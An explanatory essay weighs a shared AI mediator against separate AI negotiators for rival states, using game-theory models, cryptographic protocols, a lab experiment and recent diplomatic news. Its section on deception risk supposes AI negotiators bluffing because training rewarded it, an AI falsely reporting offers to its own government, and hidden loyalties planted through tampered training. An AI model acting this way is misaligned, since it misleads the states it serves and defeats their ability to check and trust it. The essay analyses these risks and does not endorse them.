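# One neutral AI mediator or a separate AI negotiator for each state

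## The two designs and the five tests

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence to prepare for negotiations, and researchers are studying whether it could help rival states reach agreements and keep them. The rivals could use a shared mediator, a single AI system that serves both states and aims to favour neither. Or each could use its own negotiator, an AI system that serves only that state and bargains with the other state's system. An AI system's principal is the person, organisation or state whose interests it serves. A shared mediator therefore has two principals who distrust each other, and an own negotiator has one.

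Diplomats already know this distinction from human diplomacy. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes negotiation as direct talks between the parties and mediation as dialogue supported by a neutral third party. Both sides can look into a human mediator's nationality and career, but if an AI mediator's developer is based in one of the two countries, the other has good reason to wonder what went into the training.

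No government is publicly known to have let an AI settle an agreement with another state. Most of the evidence on the two designs comes from mathematical models, simulations and disputes between private people, who, unlike states, can usually go to court if a deal breaks down.

### One dispute under both designs

Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same stretch of sea, with a gas field under it. Each knows how many of its own ships are fit to sail and how long its public would tolerate a war, but can only guess at these facts about the other. If they fight, people die, and wrecked platforms and pipelines leave the winner with a less valuable field. Fighting is the disagreement outcome, meaning what each side gets if they make no deal.

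With a shared mediator, A and B each open a confidential line to the same system. A sends its naval readiness, the state of its finances and the smallest share of the gas it would accept, and B does the same. Neither government sees the other's file. The system holds both, so it can work out whether some division would leave both better off than war, and it can propose one without handing over the figures. (The proposal still leaks a little. If the mediator suggests that A take the larger part, B learns something about what A told it.)

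Control over such a system is hard to arrange. If A alone could retrain it or give it private instructions, B would have no reason to confide in it, so both states must consent to any change. Even then, whichever party hosts the hardware can stop the system by cutting the power. The two governments also have to agree in advance on what happens to the secrets the system already holds if one of them withdraws.

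The powers the governments grant the AI determine who makes the final decision. A mediator can only recommend a settlement for the governments to accept or refuse, while an arbitrator can impose one. A commercial arbitrator can rely on a court to seize assets, but rival states are rarely subject to any similar authority. An AI arbitrator would therefore need its own way to enforce a settlement, such as control of the account that receives the gas revenue.

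When each state has its own negotiator, A gives its file to A's system and B gives its file to B's. The two systems trade offers, arguments and claims about strength, and neither sees the other's file. Each government can rewrite its system's instructions, retrain it or switch it off at any time without telling the other. Each also has the final word on the deal, unless it has authorised its system to sign. Foreign ministries already work with human envoys in much the same way, so they would probably find this design easier to accept. The drawback is that nobody in the process holds both files. Even two capable systems may miss a division that both states prefer to war, because each withholds the number that would reveal it.

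Making each state's negotiator perfectly loyal does not solve this either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, points out that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals want different things. Some proposals mix the designs, with each state's own AI helping to build or instruct a neutral one.

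### Why states miss deals they would both prefer

The political scientist James Fearon gives the standard account of this failure in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asks why states ever fight when a peaceful division could leave both better off. If A and B agree on each side's chance of winning a war, each can estimate what fighting would be worth to it after subtracting the damage. Those two amounts add up to less than the whole field, because war destroys something. Any division that gives each state its war value plus part of the remainder is therefore better for both than fighting.

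One of Fearon's answers is private information, which one side has and the other lacks, together with a motive to misstate it. Suppose A's navy is stronger than B believes. A would like to say so to get a larger share, but a weak A would say the same thing, so B has no reason to believe it. A could prove its strength by revealing where its submarines are, but it would lose some of that strength. B therefore has to gamble on one of two offers. It can make an offer generous enough for a strong A to accept, and give up more gas than it needed to if A is weak. Or it can make a smaller offer, which would save some gas if A is weak but lead to war if A is strong. A state that makes the smaller offer may be acting sensibly on what it knows.

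The other answer is a failure of commitment. A state commits when it binds itself now, in a way the other side can believe, to an action it may later prefer not to take. Suppose A and B know everything about each other's forces and agree on a fair split of the gas field. A then spends its gas revenue on ships. In five years A is much stronger and could demand the rest of the field. A can promise today that it never will, and may mean it, but no authority above both states can hold it to its word. B can foresee this and may decide to fight now, while its chances are better. More information would not help B, because it already has the facts and fears what they imply.

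Fearon also considered the possibility that some prizes cannot be divided, but found it less convincing because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

The two main causes call for different remedies. A system that learned both sides' true strength could ease the information problem but leave B just as worried about the next five years. If a system controlled the revenue account, it could hold A to its promise but still divide the gas badly if both governments had lied to it. Both problems also arise when machines bargain with each other. Hammond and colleagues list information asymmetries and difficulties with commitment and trust among the main reasons AI agents may end up in conflict.

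### The five tests

Efficiency is the most familiar of the five tests. A design does well on it if it finds a deal whenever one exists that both states prefer to the disagreement outcome, and if that deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could make one state better off without making the other worse off. A treaty that gave A almost all the gas could be Pareto-optimal, since any improvement for B would have to come out of A's share. Efficiency therefore has to be considered together with how the gains are divided.

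The commitment test concerns what happens after an agreement is signed. Some agreements hardly need commitment. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, observe that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each wanted the policy anyway, and the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The gas field case is harder because A will one day be tempted to break the deal. Hammond and colleagues list threats, extortion, and rigid or mistaken commitments among the dangers of greater power to commit. A machine that cannot back down will reliably keep sensible promises, but it will also carry out foolish threats.

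Deception risk covers three different acts, and they need different defences.

- A state can lie to an AI. A might tell the shared mediator that its navy is stronger than it is, hoping for a better proposal. It might also feed the inflated figure to its own negotiator, which would then repeat it in good faith and give B's system no bluff to detect. The defence is to check the claim against ships, satellite pictures or budgets, or to design the bargaining so that lying does not pay.
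- One AI can lie to another. A's negotiator might overstate A's strength to B's negotiator because A ordered it to, or because its training rewarded good deals and bluffing produced them. A single shared mediator closes this channel, since it has no counterpart to lie to.
- An AI can deceive the state it serves. A's negotiator might report that B had refused an offer which it never made. A shared mediator might have a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed tendency to favour one party while appearing neutral or loyal to another. An own negotiator could have one too, if B's intelligence service had tampered with its training. Checking ships is no use here. Someone has to examine the AI.

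The damage from a hidden loyalty differs between the two designs. In state A's own negotiator, it exposes A's file and weakens its bargaining. In a shared mediator, it gives the favoured state the other's secrets and influence over every proposal, while the mediator is still presented as neutral.

Verification burden means everything a state must check, about the AI systems and about the other side's conduct, before it can rely on an arrangement. For a shared mediator, this includes how the developers trained it, what hardware runs it, and whether the copy now running is the one the inspectors examined. Each state must check all this on a machine that its rival can also access. If each state has its own negotiator, each government examines only its own system. That is still a serious job, particularly for a state that bought its system from a foreign company. Under either design, someone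 must check how much gas each side pumps once the deal is in force.

The fifth test is how much each design requires rival states to trust what they cannot check. The shared mediator requires a lot of trust at the start, because A must hand over facts that B could use in a war if they leaked. Separate negotiators require little at the start but more later, when A has to decide whether to believe claims from B's system. With separate negotiators, a state with much weaker AI may also sign a deal and then wonder whether the other side got the better deal because of its AI. Mathen and Sharma warn that trust in peace processes can be undermined by unequal access to the technology and by powerful actors using AI tools for their own interests.

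### What governments do now

In most uses that governments and their advisers have described so far, AI assists one side. This is closer to a separate negotiator for each state than to a shared mediator, although people still do the bargaining.

Kirill Dmitriev gave the bluntest description in November 2026 at AI Journey, a conference run by the Russian bank Sberbank. He is Vladimir Putin's special envoy and one of the Kremlin's main channels to the American negotiators on Ukraine. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report based on the news agency TASS, describes his method in two steps. A negotiator asks a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then asks how the text could better reflect Russia's position and argue its concerns more strongly. Dmitriev also stressed that people need to check the output, according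 to the news site Minval (2026).

Accounts differ on whether he does this himself. The Ukrainian agency UNIAN (2026) reported that he uses AI to prepare for talks and draft agreements, and UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) tied this to the peace deal with Ukraine. Gândul notes that he did not say whether he had used it in those talks. All these outlets quote him on what one *can* ask a model, which fits the more cautious reading. The practice would matter in any case, because the wording of a draft can influence the final deal. A year earlier, an American 28-point peace plan had angered Ukrainian and European leaders by favouring Moscow's demands, and Reuters reported at the time that Russians had written the document it was based on.

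In May 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, revealed a more limited system, a "second brain" he had built with the open-source tool NanoClaw. It turns transcripts, speeches and other material, much of it his own, into a searchable database. The columnist Karishma Vaswani quotes his rule for it in The Korea Herald: "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability." The system helps him remember and prepare, but it does not make offers.

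The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs a research programme called the Futures Lab with money from the Pentagon's AI office. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, an NPR story from 2025, describes two of its projects. In one, researchers asked eight AI models tens of thousands of questions about deterrence and crises. Some, including GPT-4o and Claude, chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while others, including Llama and Qwen2, favoured escalation in up to 45%. The models also tended to recommend tougher action to an imaginary American, British or French diplomat and de-escalation to a Russian or Chinese one. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The difference by nationality is still a warning for anyone who would build a shared mediator on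 an ordinary commercial model, because it arose without anyone planting a hidden loyalty.

The lab's other project, Strategic Headwinds, looks more like mediation. It uses a model trained on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles setting out the Russian and Ukrainian positions to search for common ground that could lead to a ceasefire. But the model works from public statements, and neither government has confided the minimum it would really accept, so the model lacks the information that would give a shared mediator its advantage. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told NPR that AIs might eventually start a negotiation themselves and leave people to settle the final details, which would be a full version of the own-negotiator design.

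The clearest example on the neutral side is older and more modest. According to The Korea Herald column, the United Nations used a platform called Remesh during the Libyan peace process in late 2020 to gather and analyse the views of thousands of citizens. The AI assisted a human mediator and had no access to the warring parties' secrets.

The United States and China, the rivals with the most advanced AI, held a first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September 2026. They agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count. The two countries set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Donald Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans must always take part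 in military decisions made with AI. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

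## Rival states talking directly or through a mediator: a formal model

In the gas field dispute, a shared mediator holds both states' files, but it is not clear that this helps. The mediator cannot check what A and B tell it, has no money to add to a deal, and cannot stop either state from attacking. And if A has a reason to lie to B, it seems to have the same reason to lie to anyone who will use its answer to make B an offer.

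In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) worked out when such a mediator can still reduce the risk of war. They used mechanism design, the study within game theory of how to design rules that lead self-interested parties with secrets to a good outcome. They model the mediator as a rule that turns two confidential reports into a proposal, so a machine could do the job as well as a diplomat.

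### The model

Two states dispute a resource worth 1, here the gas field. Each is either strong or weak, and knows this about itself but not about its rival. Both know the probability q that a state is strong. War reduces the field's value to θ, which is less than 1. If the two states are equally strong, each expects half of what is left, or θ/2. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong one expects a share p, or pθ. The paper assumes that pθ is more than 1/2, since otherwise every state would accept an equal split.

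Two ratios are enough to solve the model. The first is λ = q/(1 − q), the odds that a state is strong. The second is γ = (pθ − 1/2)/(1/2 − θ/2). Its numerator is what a strong state gains by fighting a weak rival instead of accepting half, and its denominator is what it loses by fighting a strong rival instead. When λ is at least as large as γ, strong rivals are so common that even a strong state prefers half to war, and no mediator is needed.

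In a numerical example, half of states are strong, a strong state always beats a weak one (p = 1), and war destroys 30% of the field (θ = 0.7). A strong state gets 0.7 by fighting a weak rival and 0.35 by fighting a strong one. A weak state gets 0.35 against a weak rival and nothing against a strong one. These values give λ = 1 and γ = 0.2/0.15 = 4/3. A strong state that doesn't know whether its rival is strong expects 0.525 from war, slightly more than half, so it would reject an equal split.

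### What direct talks can achieve

If the states exchange no information, the best proposal gives one of them 0.7 and the other 0.3. The favoured state always accepts. The other accepts if it is weak but fights if it is strong, so war breaks out 50% of the time.

Suppose instead that the two governments, or their AI negotiators, first announce simultaneously whether they are strong or weak. If the announcements are honest, a strong state knows when it faces a weak one and will not accept less than 0.7. That tempts a weak state to claim strength, because the lie would get it 0.7 instead of 0.5 against a weak rival. The only deterrent is the chance that the rival really is strong, in which case both sides will have claimed strength and the liar will lose everything if the talks collapse.

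Talks between two states that both claim to be strong must collapse 80% of the time to remove a weak state's incentive to lie. A weak state that tells the truth then gets 0.5 against a weak rival and 0.3 against a strong one, an average of 0.4. If it lies, it gets 0.7 against a weak rival, while against a strong one it gets 0.5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. That also averages 0.4, so it gains nothing by lying. Both states are strong in a quarter of disputes, so 20% of all disputes end in war between two strong states that both told the truth.

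### What the mediator adds

The mediator asks each state in private whether it is strong or weak. It then draws its response at random, with odds that depend on the two answers and that both governments know beforehand. Either it announces a division, which each state is free to reject, or it refuses to mediate and the states fight. These are the best odds in the example:

| The two reports | The mediator's response |
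|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split, always |
| One strong, one weak | 0.7 for the strong state with probability 0.625; equal split with probability 0.375 |
| Both strong | Equal split with probability 0.5; refusal with probability 0.5 |

War now happens only when both states are strong and the mediator refuses, which is half of a quarter of disputes, or 12.5%.

The equal split between a strong state and a weak one is the odd entry, because the strong state could take 0.7 by force. It accepts half because it doesn't know whether its rival is weak or strong. For a strong state, the chance that its rival is weak and the mediator proposes half is 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875, and the chance that its rival is strong and the mediator proposes half is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A strong state that receives this offer should therefore put the chance of a weak rival at 0.1875/0.4375, or 3/7. Its expected payoff from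 fighting is 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, so it gains nothing by refusing.

This concealment lets the mediator refuse less often than direct talks have to collapse. A weak state that lies to a weak rival no longer gets 0.7 every time, and one that admits weakness to a strong rival sometimes gets half instead of 0.3. A refusal rate of 50% is therefore enough to make honesty and lying equally rewarding for a weak state, at an average of 0.4375. The mediator proposes half without explaining why, so it never has to say anything false.

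The paper's general formulas give the same figures. The probability of an equal split between two strong states is (2λ − γ)/(λ(γ + 1 − λ)) = 1/2, and between unequal states it is (2λ − γ)/(γ(γ + 1 − λ)) = 3/8. The probability of peace is (γ + 1)/((γ − λ + 1)(λ + 1)) = 7/8 with the mediator, and 1 − γλ/((2 + γ)(1 + λ)) = 4/5 with direct exchange.

### Why the power to enforce adds nothing here

An arbitrator facing the same two states would also ask for private reports and have to let some disputes between strong states end in war, to deter weak states from claiming to be strong. But when a strong state met a weak one, the arbitrator would award the strong state 0.625 and enforce the award. The strong state would then know that its rival was weak and would want to take 0.7 by force, but the enforcement would prevent it from doing so.

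A mediator cannot impose 0.625, but it can get the same average by proposing 0.7 five times in eight and 0.5 the other three. (The average and the probability of proposing 0.7 are both 0.625 by coincidence.) The strong state accepts either proposal. Since the average payoffs are the same as under an arbitrator, the states have the same incentive to lie, and the risk of war is 12.5% in both cases. Hörner and colleagues prove that mediators and arbitrators are equally effective for all values of λ and γ in the model.

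The result concerns only private information, and the model assumes that an accepted division settles the matter. Hörner and colleagues noted in a 2011 version of the paper that this assumption suits a resource the states can use up quickly, but that dividing future revenue brings back the commitment problem. In that case, an arbitrator who controls the revenue account still has an advantage over a mediator, because the arbitrator can enforce the division.

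### When mediation helps, and whom

The advantage over direct talks depends heavily on how common strong states are. Keeping p = 1 and θ = 0.7, the formulas give these probabilities of war:

| Share of states that are strong | No communication | Best truthful direct exchange | Best mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 55% | 55% | 22% | 5.5% |
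| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the chance that a state is strong is 40% or less, a mediator adds nothing. Two strong states must then always go to war, or weak states would claim to be strong. The mediator therefore never offers two strong states an equal split, so it can't use that offer to keep a strong state from learning that its rival is weak. Above about 57%, an equal split works without a mediator. Mediation matters between these two levels, where a state is least sure whether its rival is strong or weak.

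A mediator also helps whenever war is so destructive that γ falls below 1. A strong state can then use a different deception, which is to claim to be weak, wait for a proposal that reveals a weak rival, and attack. To counter this, the mediator sometimes proposes an unequal split even to two weak states, so that a state claiming weakness cannot be sure what its rival reported.

In the main example, replacing direct exchange with mediation raises a weak state's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.4375 but lowers a strong state's from 0.54 to 0.525, which is no more than it would expect from going straight to war. A government that knows it is strong might therefore prefer to talk directly. When Hörner and colleagues added a stage in which both states must agree to mediation, they found some equilibria in which the states always accept the mediator and others in which they never do. (An equilibrium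 is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone.) The need for consent is a practical obstacle for an AI mediator, because the state most reluctant to agree may also have the better AI.

Small doubts or mistakes could also undermine the scheme, because weak states are exactly indifferent between honesty and lying, and strong ones between accepting half and fighting. When people played a game of this kind in a laboratory, a computer mediator brought no more peace than direct messages did. A designer could make honesty and accepting half slightly better than the alternatives by having the mediator settle 40% of the cases between strong states instead of half, and propose the equal split to unequal pairs 27.5% of the time. The probability of war would rise to 15%, still below the 20% under direct talks.

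### The mediator must be able to walk away

All the results so far depend on the refusals. If the mediator cared so much about peace that it always found a division both states would accept, strong and weak states would have to receive the same share on average, since otherwise one type would pretend to be the other. That average cannot exceed 0.5, but a strong state expects 0.525 from war, so no such mediator can exist in the model. Hörner and colleagues give the general proof in an appendix to their working paper and conclude that a mediator who seeks peace in all circumstances does no better than direct talks.

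The political scientist Andrew Kydd had already objected to models of this type on that ground in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003). He points out that the mediator must deliberately let a conflict happen after learning enough to prevent it. He argues that no human mediator who wants peace could credibly promise to do this, and that the mediator in such models is really an automaton.

Hörner and colleagues draw their evidence that real mediators quit from a dataset of 134 mediation attempts. After roughly 42% of the failures, the mediator did not try again with the same two states for at least ten years. That fits the model, but a mediator may stay away for many reasons, and they do not treat the figures as conclusive. They also describe how Kofi Annan suspended the talks he was leading in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007, which made the two sides take the process more seriously.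 Annan was using the threat of departure to get a settlement, whereas the model requires a mediator who leaves for good, at random, even when both sides have been honest and a fair deal is available.

Kydd's complaint could almost serve as a specification for an AI mediator. A program can draw a random number and end the talks, and engineers from both states can read the code that makes it do so. The weaker point is its owners, who may not let a refusal stand. In the main example, each government can infer from a refusal that the other is strong, and each would then rather have half the field than the 0.35 it can expect from war. If they would then restart the program or settle by telephone, a weak state will foresee this and lie at the outset. Hörner and colleagues considered renegotiation and doubted that states which had just failed with a mediator would sit down again by themselves. That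 may be true of exhausted delegations, but two governments that jointly control a program can run it again in a minute.

### If the secret is the cost of war

The model covers secrets that affect who would win a war, such as how many ships are fit to sail. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) studied secrets about how bad a war would be for each side, such as how long its public would tolerate the fighting. They found that a mediator with no information of its own adds nothing to direct talks.

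In their example, one state makes a final offer to another. Fighting costs the first state 0.1, as both know. It costs the second either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the second state knows which. The first state can make an offer that both types would accept, which gives it 0.1 more than its chance of victory. Or it can make a stingier offer that only the high-cost type would accept. This brings war half the time but gives the first state an average of 0.2 more than its chance of victory, so it makes the stingier offer. Talking first does not help, because a state with a high cost of war would always claim a low one to get the better offer. It would tell a mediator the same thing if the mediator's advice was going to influence the offer. If the advice had no influence, the state might tell the truth, but the offer would not change.

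Fey and Ramsay then prove more generally that if a state can always choose war over a settlement and the only secrets are the states' costs of war, direct talks can produce exactly the same outcomes as a mediator. In the proof, the states replace the mediator by each announcing its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. Neither state can bias the result as long as the other picks its number uniformly at random, so the result can replace the mediator's private random draw. The states then look up what the mediator would have recommended for those costs and that draw, and if either departs from the recommendation, both go to war.

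Speaking openly is harmless here because B's cost of war doesn't affect what A would get by fighting. When the secret is B's strength, learning that B is weak raises what A expects to get by fighting, so A would no longer accept a division it would have accepted in ignorance. Confidentiality therefore helps when B's secret is about its ships, but not when it is about its public's patience for war. Most real disputes involve both kinds of secret, and neither theorem covers that combination.

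Some historical evidence supports Fey and Ramsay. They reanalysed data on 688 disputes that began between 1937 and 1984 and found that go-betweens who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite the political scientist Burcu Savun, who estimated a chance of success of about 40% for mediators with a lot of independent information and 1.4% for those with none. However, her measure of information counts embassies, trade and alliances, which also give a mediator ways to put pressure on the two sides.

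### A mediator with information of its own

A shared AI might well have such information, for example from satellite images or shipping records, but Kydd's main argument is about whether the two states would believe it. Suppose the mediator sees signs that B is ready to fight and advises A to make a concession. A mediator whose only goal is peace would give the same advice without having seen anything, because concessions make war less likely, so A can't tell from the advice whether B is ready to fight.

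A can believe a friendly mediator that advises restraint, because the mediator shares some of A's interest in a good deal and would have told A to stand firm if B had looked weak. In Kydd's model, the mediator has to lean towards the state it is advising, but not so far that it would discourage a concession that state would want to make. Kydd contrasts two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who sympathised with Britain, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falklands. The warning was true, but Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 Russia, which was close to Serbia, told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

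Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006), however, combines a model with historical data and finds that impartial mediators generally outperform biased ones. Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) concludes that mediators who favour one side are ineffective at building trust between the parties, as are those who care only about cooperation.

Neutrality alone does not solve this problem for an AI mediator. But Kydd's mediator can choose what to say, whereas a program could be built to report only what its sensors show. If both governments could confirm that it does so even when a lie would be more soothing, A would have no reason to discount the warning. Confirming this would require them to check the program and the sensors for rigging, which adds to the verification burden.

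### A limit on every design

Even the best mediator in the example leaves a 12.5% risk of war. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that some loss of this sort is unavoidable in a large class of bargains.

Suppose A owns an islet that B would like to buy. Each state knows what the islet is worth to itself. To the other, that value could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the two ranges overlap, and neither value gives any clue to the other. The theorem says that no procedure can meet all of these conditions at once:

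- a sale takes place whenever B values the islet more than A does
- each state does best by acting on its true value
- each state expects to do at least as well as by staying away
- no outsider puts in money.

If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a sale would be worthwhile half the time. The best possible procedure completes a sale only when B's value exceeds A's by at least 0.25, which happens 28% of the time. The missed sales would mostly have brought small gains, so the two states still get about 84% of the total possible gain. In this case they do not need a mediator, because simultaneous sealed bids, with the price set halfway between them, can do just as well.

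The limit applies to both shared mediators and separate negotiators. By the revelation principle, a mediator could imitate any negotiation between two AI systems by asking each state for its secret and then playing out both sides' strategies. So if no mediator can reach full efficiency, no pair of negotiators can either, however intelligent they are. The theorem relies on continuous ranges, whereas a state in the Hörner model is either strong or weak. Hörner and colleagues caution that the equality of mediators and arbitrators might depend on this simplification.

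Each way around the theorem relaxes one of its conditions. A third country could subsidise the deal. Inspectors could check the states' claims, so that the procedure no longer relies on what each state says about itself. Or the states may not know their own values at the start. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who privately helps each party discover its value step by step while proposing terms. They find that this always allows an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot achieve. An AI mediator that helped a ministry work out what an islet was worth to it would play a similar role, but the ministry would have to let a system that also serves its rival take part in its deliberations.

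### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

The strongest reply in favor of separate negotiators is that states can get the benefits of confidential mediation without a mediator. In Fey and Ramsay's model, two states replace the mediator with a pair of random numbers, but they also have to announce their secrets. The reply therefore depends on whether two AI negotiators could compute the mediator's proposal without revealing the secrets used to produce it.

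Whether ordinary conversation can replace a mediator depends on the number of parties. Françoise Forges showed in *Universal Mechanisms* (1990) that four or more players can achieve by talking among themselves whatever a mediator could have achieved for them. Two players cannot always do so, because everything one says reaches the other and there is no third party to hold part of a secret or confirm a message.

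Cryptography can let two players do without a mediator. Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), considered a mediator who draws a pair of recommendations at random and privately gives one to each player. They designed a protocol that lets the two players make the draw themselves, with each learning only its own recommendation and what that implies about the other's. Their result covers games in which the players start with no secrets. To replace a mediator who also collects confidential reports, the states need secure two-party computation, a more general method that Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s.

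In one version for the gas field, A's machine converts the mediator's table of odds into a scrambled form, with a separate key for each possible input. It sends B's machine the scrambled table and the keys for A's own report, which look the same whether A is strong or weak. B's machine gets the keys for B's report through oblivious transfer, which hides from A which keys B took and prevents B from taking any others. Both machines also feed in secret random numbers, which together serve as the dice. B's machine can now unlock one result, such as "equal split", and pass it to A. Additional proofs let each side confirm that the other followed the rules without seeing its input. A strong state that receives an offer of half knows as little about its rival as it would with a human mediator, so the risk of war is again 12.5%.

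This arrangement is much easier to trust, because no shared machine holds both states' files and each government can write and inspect its own software. The Hörner comparison, in which mediation beats direct talks, does not contradict this, because the direct talks it models consist of plain messages.

The protocol protects secrets only from opponents with limited computing power, and only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Depending on the version, these might be factoring large numbers, a problem related to discrete logarithms, or problems on high-dimensional lattices. Nobody has proved that any of them is hard. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. It did not name the algorithms, but said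 that the newer American post-quantum standards are not affected. A rival can also store the messages and attack them years later, which matters a great deal for a submarine's noise signature but much less for this month's bargaining position.

The two machines also cannot guarantee that both governments learn the result at the same moment. If B learns first that the result is a refusal, it could blame a technical fault and ask for another run, hoping for a different result. The states would have to agree beforehand that an interrupted run counts as a refusal, and then keep to that agreement without a mediator to end the talks for them.

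Finally, both governments must agree on exactly what to compute. That is easy for a table with three rows, but a shared AI that reads thousands of confidential pages and exercises judgement is a much larger computation, and running it under encryption would be slow and expensive. Encryption also would not prevent bias. If the model the two states agreed to run has a hidden loyalty to A, its proposal will be biased even if the protocol works correctly.

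## A laboratory test with a computer as mediator

In the model's main example, the best mediator cuts the risk of war to 12.5%, compared with 20% for the best direct talks. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested whether people would get that benefit from a computer running exactly the program the theory recommends. Casella's *CV* (2026) lists the journal version as *On the Fragility of Mediation* (2025). The figures below come from the November 2020 working paper.

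### The experiment

The 144 players, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College, played in 12 sessions of 12. In each round the software paired them anonymously and told each player privately whether he or she was strong or weak. Each pair had 100 points to divide, and "war" had the same results as in the main example. A strong player facing a weak one got 70 points, and two players of equal strength got 35 each. The chance of being strong was one in two in half the sessions and one in three in the others. Players earned $28 on average for about 90 minutes.

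Every session included 20 rounds of direct talks. The two players simultaneously sent each other the message "strong" or "weak", or stayed silent, and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. Peace followed if the two demands added up to no more than 100. In another 20 rounds, the players sent the same messages confidentially to the computer. It then either refused to mediate or proposed a division, which either player could reject. A screen in the room displayed the program's odds throughout. After some practice rounds, half the sessions began with direct talks and half with the computer.

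When half the players were strong, the computer used the odds from the main example, which sometimes hide from a strong player that its rival is weak. When only a third were strong, concealment could not work, so the computer used a simpler program. It proposed an equal split to two weak players and a 70–30 split to unequal pairs three times in four. It refused to mediate for the other unequal pairs and for every pair in which both players claimed to be strong. If everyone told the truth and accepted every proposal, the first program would bring peace in 87.5% of rounds and the second in 77.8%.

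The comparison favoured the computer because the players had no public random draw. In the model, the best direct talks need one to decide when talks between two strong states collapse.

### More honesty but no more peace

| Chance of being strong | Who received the messages | Weak players who admitted weakness | Strong players who accepted 50 | Weak players who accepted 30 | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
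| 1/2 | The rival | 31% | – | – | 57% |
| 1/2 | Computer mediator | 57% | 64% | 89% | 55% |
| 1/2 | Human mediator | 38% | 68% | 88% | 50% |
| 1/3 | The rival | 30% | – | – | 49% |
| 1/3 | Computer mediator | 64% | 17% | 80% | 46% |
| 1/3 | Human mediator | 49% | 54% | 69% | 40% |

(The acceptance rates are for players who had reported their strength truthfully, except the 17%. In those sessions the computer offered 50 only to strong players who had claimed to be weak.)

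Confidentiality affected the messages as the theory predicted. Weak players were about twice as likely to admit weakness to the computer as to their rival. Strong players told the truth more than 80% of the time when half the players were strong, and more than 65% of the time when a third were, whoever received the message. But the small differences in how often players reached peace with the computer and through direct talks were not statistically significant, and both peace rates with the computer were far below the prediction.

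The players rarely made obvious blunders, such as refusing 50 when weak. In the sessions with equal numbers of strong and weak players, the extra wars had two main causes. Weak players who claimed to be strong made the computer refuse to mediate more often, and honest strong players turned down more than a third of the equal splits it offered them.

Distrust of the computer is a poor explanation for this result, because the computer had no side to favour and everyone could see its rules. States would need reasons to trust a real shared mediator, whereas this one was trustworthy by design. The experiment therefore shows what can still go wrong once states trust their mediator.

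### The same program allows several outcomes

People can respond to the same announced program in different ways. When half the players are strong, universal honesty and acceptance is only one equilibrium. Suppose instead that everyone is honest but strong players refuse an offer of 50. A strong player who accepts will get 50 only if the rival also accepts, and only weak rivals do. War against a weak rival yields 70, so the strong player does better by refusing too. This is therefore also an equilibrium, but only 56.25% of disputes end in peace. In another equilibrium, no weak player admits weakness and peace falls to 12.5%.

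Casella and colleagues therefore give the multiple equilibria as one reason for the disappointing result. The theoretical prediction is based on the most peaceful equilibrium, but nothing in the program leads people to it. Of the 72 people in these sessions, only five always told the truth and always accepted 50 when strong. Another four always told the truth but always refused 50 when strong.

### A few lies are enough

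The best equilibrium is also extremely fragile, because it leaves strong players indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting. Suppose that one weak player in ten now claims to be strong, and everyone else is honest. The offer of 50 can come about in three ways:

- the rival is strong: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- the rival is weak and honest: 0.45 × 0.375 ≈ 0.169
- the rival is weak and lying: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

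The chance that the rival is weak is therefore 0.194/0.444, or 43.7%, compared with 42.9% when nobody lies. Fighting is worth 0.437 × 70 + 0.563 × 35 = 50.3 points. That is less than a third of a point above 50, but a player who cares only about points should refuse. Every other strong player can make the same calculation, and once they expect each other to refuse, they no longer have a good reason to accept. If they all refuse, peace drops from 87.5% to about 53%.

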